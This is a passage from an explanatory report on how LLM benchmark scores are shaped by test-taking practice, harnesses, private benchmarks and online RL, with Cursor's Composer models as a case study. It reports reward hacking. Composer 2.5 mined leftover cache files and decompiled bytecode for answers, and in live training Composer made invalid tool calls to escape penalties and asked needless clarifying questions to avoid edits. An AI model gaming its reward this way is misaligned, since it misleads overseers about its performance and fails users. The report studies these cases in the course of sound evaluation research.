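Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the real newer models had. The lead disappeared when the researchers then fine-tuned both groups.

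The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as its answer. In this format, newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively. The lead on MMLU nearly disappeared in the cloze format. Memorised answers should help in either format, so the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

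The case is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Practice on other multiple-choice tests can teach a model to pick a letter, but it is unlikely to teach much of the law or medicine that MMLU asks about. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples can teach mathematics, so equal preparation may have given the older models some of the ability that GSM8K is supposed to measure.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of model families. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, trained on data with little test-like material, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. The apparent gain since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank by a factor of five to six.

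Newer models still tend to have the benefit of being cheaper to run. The comparison holds pretraining compute equal, and developers of newer models tend to spend that compute on training smaller models for longer. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but is much more expensive to run.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The same data are also relevant to emergence, the observation that models score no better than chance on some tasks until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. This troubles forecasters because they can't use tests of small models to predict what larger ones will do.

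Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning. Without any task examples, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 examples, this threshold fell by a factor of more than 20, to about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after.

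Some of the apparent jump on MMLU therefore came from the format. Small models, for instance, strongly tend to choose option A, which hides whatever they know about the subject. Switching to a measure that gives partial credit did not remove the jump, although an earlier explanation was that steady improvement can look sudden because accuracy gives no credit for a near miss. The practice examples moved the threshold and smoothed the curve, but this does not mean that every sudden ability is an effect of unfamiliar tasks.

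### Changing 7% of the data late in pretraining

Hardt's group had to infer what developers had put into their pretraining data. A developer can test the effect of that data directly, as the Chinese video company Bilibili did with a 1.9-billion-parameter model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that started from the same pretraining checkpoint and continued for 50,000 steps each. One run used only natural text, with extra weight on books, encyclopedias and academic papers. The other differed only in adding 7% instruction data.

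| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

Both checkpoints would normally count as base models, yet the GSM8K score more than doubled from one to the other. The gains on MMLU and GSM8K are about as large as the leads that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for newer models. A benchmark table that lists only a model's name, its size and the word "base" doesn't show this difference, which is large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

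There was only one run of each kind, and the scores alone can't separate familiarity with the format from knowledge that the instruction data contained. Fine-tuning both checkpoints on the same task data and testing them again would help. The fall on HellaSwag is also hard to interpret, because Bilibili released two models from a separate pair of runs, and the one trained with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag than the one trained without it. Over six benchmarks, the released models averaged 64.92 with instruction data and 50.61 without.

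### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues end their paper with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,300 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the organisers let everyone do the same. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this idea into a general procedure and tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families, had up to 14 billion parameters, and included base and instruction-tuned versions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in subjects from grammar to medicine.

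For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same training examples, which are separate from the test questions. They made five passes through the examples at each of three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. They kept the checkpoint that did best on a third set of questions and ran it on the test. Repeating this for every combination took 1,464 fine-tuned models. The procedure was the same for every model, though the best learning rate could differ.

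If the benchmarks measure something general about the models, they should rank them in a similar order. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. The benchmarks agree on two of the three pairs, since both put A and B above C, and disagree on the order of A and B. So τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

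With ordinary testing, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. After equal preparation it was 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before equal preparation and about 12% after.

| Rankings compared | Ordinary testing | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
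| NQ-Open (short factual answers) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks of language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks and prediction of ordinary text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Low agreement between benchmarks in the same subject is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its score on the benchmark closest to their own work. Before preparation, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed barely more than two benchmarks chosen at random.

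The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six because fine-tuning on them gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The finding therefore applies to tests on which this kind of preparation works.

### Predicting text and the single factor

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values for better predictions. It is close to what pretraining improves, but researchers largely stopped using it to compare models because it seemed to be a poor guide to performance on tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured it on text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a repository of scientific papers, all written in 2025, after all the models had been released. With ordinary testing, the perplexity rankings agreed poorly with the benchmark rankings, at a τ of 0.48. When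 the researchers fine-tuned the models before both measurements, agreement rose to 0.74.

A base model's perplexity before any fine-tuning also predicted its benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.78. This is the best evidence that the new rankings reflect something the models already had, because fine-tuning could not have affected the earlier measurement. Developers can also use perplexity to choose a base model for further training without fine-tuning every candidate first. The correlation was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, with a τ of 0.51, probably because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

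The researchers then used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in the full table of scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for 70% of the variance with ordinary testing and 86% after equal preparation. Among the Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Earlier researchers had interpreted the smaller components as special skills such as reasoning or coding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these components may instead reflect how much each model had practised for particular tests.

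The dominant component rises with pretraining compute. This is expected, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a 200-fold difference in size will account for much of the variance on almost any test. The finding lends some support to indices that combine many benchmarks into one number, but it may not hold for a handful of leading models of similar size, whose strengths could differ in ways that matter to a buyer. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang treats the nature of the factor as an open question and names data quality, architecture and training choices as other likely influences.

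### Benchmarks without training data

The procedure needs a training set for every benchmark, and many newer benchmarks have none. An evaluator can collect examples from elsewhere, but the result depends on which examples they choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

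Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs one labelled example. RL first trains the model on that example, mainly to teach it the format. The model then answers each test question many times, and RL rewards the answers that match its most common one. This second stage never uses the correct answers. To check for overfitting to the test questions, they trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Using a different labelled example changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

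They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published results, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. When all the models received the same preparation, the lead almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That may go too far, because their preparation is itself RL on competition mathematics, so it gave the base model a version of the training that several of the other models had already received. The experiment shows that the base model could catch up with little extra training, which fits the view that RL brings out abilities a model already has. But before the preparation, the base model was noticeably worse for a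 user who wanted these problems solved.

### Potential and finished products

The method is also hard to apply to closed commercial models, a problem Zhang and colleagues blame on the providers. Cost is another obstacle, though the researchers point out that an evaluator needs fewer benchmarks if rankings carry over from one to another.

Even with full access, the method measures only what Zhang and colleagues call model potential, meaning how well a model performs after adaptation to a task. A company needs to know this if it plans to fine-tune an open model on its own data, as does a developer choosing between checkpoints halfway through pretraining. The group's leaderboard, LM-Harmony's *train-before-test*, is meant for such readers. Ordinary scores are more useful to someone who will use a model as it comes, because the developer's work on making the model answer questions properly is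 part of the product, and removing its effect would hide a real advantage.

It is also unclear how far the results extend. The first study included models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the same pattern appeared in a further 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The larger study stopped at 14 billion, and the newest model families it tested, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, are now well behind the best models. Only two of its 24 benchmarks required the model to write out an answer, and none required an agent to act over many steps.

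Equal preparation for agent tasks would be much harder to define. A model would need practice in a training environment, and the evaluator would have to decide how many attempts it gets and which harness it uses. The tool-use experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest that these choices matter, since a light harness raised the scores of base models but lowered the scores of their post-trained versions. A fixed set of examples might also be enough for one model and far too few for another that still can't write a valid tool call.

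### What Hardt thinks benchmarks can rank

In an October 2026 interview with Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, Quanta Magazine summed up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable." He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains on its page about the book that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for decades. Benchmarks helped drive the field's progress, even though this practice should have produced models that were good only at the tests.

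Part of the explanation may be that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring how capable they are. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers in which small changes to the test data altered the scores considerably but left the order of the models much the same. Rankings on ImageNet also carried over to other image tests. The pattern is weaker for language models, which the group attributes to developers training them on very different and often secret data. On this view, a benchmark can still produce a ranking that holds on other tests, provided the models have had equal preparation.

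In an October 2025 draft, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommended making their train-before-test method "a default component" of language-model benchmarking. In the final version, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2026, they recommend it more modestly, as a standard alongside ordinary testing, which they consider the better guide to whether a model is ready to use.

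## One open model retrained for one product: Composer 2

Train-before-test gives every model the same practice so that researchers can compare the models' potential. A company selling a product may instead train one model heavily on the kind of work its customers do, with the tools they use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, released such a model, Composer 2, in March 2026. It scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks to languages other than Python.

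Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training. Cursor also ran the original Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, so outsiders can work out part of what the retraining added.

### Choosing the starting weights

The published weights of Kimi K2.5, which Cursor calls its base model, had already been through post-training. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot pretrained the network on about 15 trillion tokens of text and another 15 trillion of mixed text and images, then trained it on example answers and with RL. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for any one token. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2 therefore shows what further training adds to a model that could already work as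 an agent.

Cursor considered three open models and gave each three tests. Kimi K2.5 scored highest, at 83.2%, on a quiz about programming facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. GLM-5 scored 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model could reconstruct a file after many edits and predict Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it was strong in general and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

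Cursor deliberately left agent benchmarks out of this choice. Its researchers had found them less useful for predicting the final result, because RL can change a model's agentic abilities so much. A high agent score may therefore be a poor reason to choose a model for retraining, even if it is a good reason to use that model unchanged.

### More pretraining, mostly on code

The first stage was continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further to predict text. The model doesn't attempt tasks or use tools at this stage. Cursor trained on a large dataset, mostly code. It used most of the computing power on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to sequences of 256,000 so the model could handle long sessions. A short phase of supervised training on example coding tasks followed.

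Cursor tracked progress by the model's loss on its private code. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.7, the model gives the right token a probability of about 50%, taking the geometric average.

Cursor used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether better prediction of code leads to a better agent. It gave the model three different amounts of continued pretraining, each a fixed multiple of the last, then trained all three versions on the same small set of examples and gave them identical RL runs. The versions with lower loss before RL had higher reward after the same number of RL steps.

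This experiment changed one layer and held the later ones fixed, which Cursor did not do with Composer 2 itself. It is good evidence that continued pretraining can make later RL more productive. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush makes the stronger claim that better knowledge in the base model reliably produces a better agent. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence for "reliably". The experiment also measured reward on Cursor's training tasks, so it doesn't show how many points continued pretraining added on Terminal-Bench.

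### How a training environment turns a task into a reward

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the next version of the model, describes one way to build a training environment from an existing project. An agent deletes one feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to reimplement that feature. The feature's tests fail after the deletion and should pass once it is correctly restored, so the environment can compute a reward without a human grader.

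Cursor used the common form of RL that judges each attempt against the average of its group:

advantageᵢ = rewardᵢ − average reward of the group.

Attempts below the average have a negative advantage, and training makes their actions less likely. Many RL methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Cursor does not. This division can make a small difference in style count as much as the difference between working and broken code. Suppose three attempts earn a reward of 1 and a fourth, which also passes the tests, earns 0.98 because of a small fault in style. After the division, the fourth attempt has an advantage of about −1.7, the same as if it had failed and earned 0.

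Cursor rewarded the model for good coding style and clear communication as well as for passing tests, and penalised habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It added some rewards during the training run to correct new problems, as when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

Another term penalises effort, which combines the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt uses into a single quantity x:

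C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

The constants k and q set how quickly the penalty levels off. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, one more unit of effort adds about 0.5 to the penalty when x is 3 but only 0.1 when x is 99. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly and less strongly to cut short hard ones. Some of this training was aimed at tidy and economical work, which the two headline benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, don't score.

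A model can also earn a reward computed by software in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model had recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Rewarding these attempts gave the model practice at finding traces of the answer. A model with that skill could score higher on a benchmark whose containers hold similar traces.

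### Practice with the tools of the test

Cursor ran RL in simulated coding sessions that copied its product as closely as possible. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment. The model could read and edit files, run commands, search the code and search the web. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of those servers for training. However, Cursor sometimes made the tools stricter than in the product or removed some of them. To test the model, Cursor used a fixed version of the software its customers use.

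This practice can raise a score without making the model better at programming in general. The model learns each tool's name, how to write its arguments and how much text it returns, so it makes fewer failed calls. It may also learn habits that suit the harness, such as searching by meaning, which isn't possible in a harness that offers only keyword search.

Long sessions are a clearer example. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses shorten the history by using a separate prompt to ask a model for a summary. Cursor instead made summarising part of RL. If the whole attempt succeeded, training reinforced the summaries along with the code, and it discouraged summaries that had lost important details. *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that this method produces fewer errors than separate prompting and uses fewer tokens. The model's weights now hold part of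 a skill that the harness usually supplies, and that skill may be of little use in a harness that manages history differently.

### Average and best-of-K results

During RL, Cursor tested the model on tasks kept out of training, including some from CursorBench, its private benchmark. Average performance rose together with best-of-K performance, which counts only the best of K attempts. Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. If so, Composer 2 would support the disputed view that RL adds abilities rather than only making existing ones more reliable.

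The result does show that RL in this case improved the average without reducing best-of-K. But best-of-K can rise a lot without any new solutions. If RL raises a model's chance of solving a task from 2% to 30% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from about 15% to 94%, even though it could already solve the task. Losses may also appear only with many attempts, as in the study by Oh and colleagues. To show that Composer 2 had gained new solutions, Cursor would need to find tasks that the model almost never solved before RL, even with a very large number of attempts, but often solved afterwards.

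### Composer 2 beside Kimi K2.5

The published scores allow two comparisons, one with Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot tested it and one with Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's setup | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| CursorBench-3 | – | 36.0% | 61.3% |

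On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 0.7 points higher than the result Moonshot published for Kimi K2.5, but 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, the leads are 10.9 and 14.4 points. The larger leads are better estimates of the effect of retraining because both models ran in the same harness, so the differences can be credited to the change in weights, at least in Cursor's harness.

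The published results are not enough to divide these gains further among continued pretraining, the supervised examples and RL. All three changed the same weights, and Cursor did not release scores for a version of Composer 2 that skipped one of them. The training environments also affect the score only through the weights, so measuring their contribution would require training a second copy of the model for as long in different environments.

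The harness's contribution is uncertain too. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's setup, but the two tests differed in other ways. Moonshot used an in-house harness with a few basic tools and, according to Tabbit's summary of the settings, system prompts written for these tests. Cursor added only a short request to solve the issue. For Terminal-Bench, Moonshot used the standard Terminus-2 harness and turned off the model's thinking mode because, according to a copy of the model card from the hosting company DeepInfra, its method of managing long histories in that mode did not work with Terminus-2.

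Moving a model into Cursor's harness doesn't change its score by a fixed amount, either. GLM-5 scored 6.4 points below its developer's figure on SWE-bench Multilingual but 3.4 points above it on Terminal-Bench.

Composer 2's result in Moonshot's setup is missing. If it scored about 73% on SWE-bench Multilingual there, retraining would have done little more than recover the points Kimi K2.5 lost in Cursor's harness. A score near 82% would mean that the whole gain from retraining also appeared in Moonshot's setup.

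### Trained in one harness, tested in another

Several groups have run this kind of comparison on much smaller models. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the form of the tools' output, the handling of history and the required workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 243 (3⁵) possible harnesses. Some versions gave the tools meaningless names and added decoy tools that did nothing.

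They used RL to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in the plainest of these harnesses. After training, it scored 59.8% in that harness on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office and file-handling tasks. Its average score in 18 other harnesses from the same family rose from 34.8% to 48.1%, and its score in Claude Code rose from 37.6% to 46.0%. Much of what the model learned therefore carried over to other harnesses.

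To check whether the first copy scored lower elsewhere because the other harnesses were harder to use, the researchers trained a second copy for the same number of steps in 18 varied harnesses. None of these were among the 18 used for testing. The second copy scored 59.6% in the plain harness and 58.6% in the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar harnesses were thus only slightly harder for a model with varied practice, and most of the first copy's drop in them came from specialisation. In Claude Code, varied practice raised the score only to 49.6%, so specialisation explains less of the difference there.

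The comparison covered twelve combinations of three benchmarks, two model sizes and two RL methods. In two of them, the model trained in the plain harness scored about a point lower in Claude Code than the untrained model. The plain harness may also have been an unlucky choice. When Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model in each of four single harnesses, its average score in Claude Code ranged from 28.6% to 36.1%, and the plain harness produced the lowest score. Varied training reached 37.2%, only 1.1 points above the best single harness.

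In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a similar Qwen3 model on everyday office tasks, first with examples from a stronger model and then with RL. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a light harness, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table gives pass@1 on ClawEval, a benchmark of such tasks.

| Practice | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
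|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Practice in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. The model started lower in OpenClaw and Codex, so the relative gains were much closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex. But the version that also practised in Codex scored nearly twice as high there as the ZeroClaw-only version, so the low Codex score was not a fixed limit of the model.

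In a third study, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Two versions of RL raised the average score in those harnesses by 0.48 and 0.77 points, and neither brought a significant gain in a fifth, unfamiliar harness. The gains in the training harnesses were also too small to rule out chance, so the study provides little evidence of how well a large improvement would carry over. By comparison, average scores differed by up to 7.13 points between the four harnesses.

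Some developers now train against this kind of specialisation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a coding model can come to rely on its training harness for cues about when to review its work and when to stop, and then plan badly in a harness without those cues. KAT-Coder's developers therefore used several harnesses in RL. Laguna's developers run RL for their coding models in the harness they sell, as Cursor does, but they also trained on attempts recorded in three outside harnesses (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

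Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5 would therefore probably be smaller in another harness than in Cursor's. It is hard to guess how much smaller, because Composer 2 is more than 30 times larger than any model in these experiments and had far more training. The specialisation doesn't hurt customers who use Composer 2 inside Cursor, but it makes 61.7% less reliable as a general measure of the weights.

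### Composer 2.5

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* lists its scores as 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which are 6.1 and 7.6 points above Composer 2's. Moonshot's training was the same for both models, so it cannot explain the difference.

Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and made or chose harder ones as the model improved. It also added a method for correcting single mistakes in long attempts. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. Training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards its predictions with the hint. This directly teaches the model which tools Cursor's harness has.

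The two models' scores show that Cursor's later process worked better than its earlier one on the same starting weights. The whole gain can't be credited to more RL, because Cursor also changed the algorithm it used for continued pretraining, and the product's harness may have changed in the two months between the releases.

Some outside evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of hard software tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Cursor offers the model only in its own products, so outsiders cannot test it in a neutral harness. The rankings therefore reflect the model and Cursor's harness together.

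### CursorBench and the developer's own test

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi K2.5 was 25.3 points on CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its engineers' work. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that a tool traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the finished code becomes the reference solution. Other AI agents grade the answers.

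In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with production logs full of unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which kept the error from an earlier attempt and raised it again at the end. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual.

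Cursor has sensible reasons for keeping a private test. Developers often give agents short, vague requests, which most public benchmarks don't include. Private tasks are also less likely to end up in training data. CursorBench may well be more informative than SWE-bench for a company choosing a model for Cursor's users.

CursorBench is weaker evidence of how Composer 2 compares with its rivals. Cursor sells one of the ranked models and also chooses the tasks, harness and graders. Rush writes that Cursor uses CursorBench throughout training. Even if the model never trains on the tasks, a company that keeps making choices that raise one score will partly fit its model to that test. Task selection may also affect the ranking, since each task comes from a request that an agent in Cursor's harness had already turned into usable code.

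In Cursor's results for ten models, Composer 2 came second on CursorBench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual, using the scores from Cursor's harness. This could mean that CursorBench favours Cursor's model or that it measures the work Cursor trained the model to do, and the rankings alone are not enough to tell which. Cursor did publish an unfavourable result on CursorBench, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 by 63.9% to 61.3%. Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings match measurements from live users better than public benchmarks do, though Cursor makes those measurements too.

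CursorBench's tasks are private, so outsiders cannot run them to check the scores. Epoch AI lists CursorBench among its benchmarks but takes the numbers from Cursor's leaderboard, so the listing does not independently confirm them.

The test also changes. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3 and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, a difference of about 2 points. When both were tested on version 3.1, Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher, according to Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026). That puts Composer 2 at about 52% on the newer version.

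Cursor's stake in the results has since grown. By July 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside Cursor. An early copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally gone into the training data. Cursor disclosed on its leaderboard that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, and it left the benchmark out of the launch materials, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* on Grok 4.5 noted. Keeping the tasks private had protected them from other companies' training data but not from Cursor's own, and the size of the resulting advantage is unknown.

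## Feedback from users as part of the system being scored

Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions before releasing it. The company also trains Composer models after release, using users' reactions, so customers may be using different weights from the ones tested for the published score.

A simulation can imitate a developer's computer fairly well, but it is much harder to imitate the developer who gives the instructions and judges the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give this as their main reason for training on real use.

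### How accepting a suggestion becomes a reward

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on what users accept and reject.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

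0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise the reward learns to show nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions it could lead to.

Cursor then changes the weights with a policy gradient, a standard RL method:

change in weights ∝ average of (reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)).

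Here π is the probability the model gave to the action. The formula is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, which researchers call on-policy data. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can collect data for the next update. For Tab this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want, which is an improvement, but these figures don't show that Tab became better at writing code. Most coding benchmarks wouldn't measure this improvement, because they give no credit for leaving a task alone.

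### A new Composer every five hours

Composer does longer jobs than Tab, but the training loop is similar:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens from these sessions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
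5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Users' reactions are a noisy signal, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor reported results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. The test ran in Auto, a setting where Cursor picks the model. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

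Random assignment makes this decent evidence that the new version caused the changes. But Cursor did not publish the number of users, the margins of error or the number of checkpoints between the two versions. The first two of the three measures also resemble the signals used in training, so some improvement on them is unsurprising. None of the three measures can be converted into points on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench.

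### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also led to reward hacking. Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those examples from training and avoided the penalty. This accidentally had the same effect as the zero reward that Tab's designers had chosen for showing no suggestion. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

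The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often the right response to a vague request, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where nobody answers questions, asking instead of editing would probably lower the score.

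Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, because users who need working code will not put up with it for long. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both of these cases, the reward did not capture that, at least for a while.

### How a score goes out of date

A model that gets a new checkpoint every five hours could change more than 100 times in a month under the same name. A benchmark score measures only one of those checkpoints. Later ones may perform better or worse than the score indicates, and readers can't tell which.

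Cursor's regression tests limit the problem but may not remove it. Suppose a company compares each checkpoint with the one before, and its tests are too noisy to detect a drop of less than 1 point. Ten checkpoints in a row could each lose half a point and pass, leaving the model 5 points worse. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would expose the decline.

Slower updates cause the same problem. In the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to it in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Adding a date to the name helps, as in "ChatGPT-4o (20241120)", which appeared on one public leaderboard. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Two customers could then be using different weights on the same day, so a single score would not describe both.

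### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

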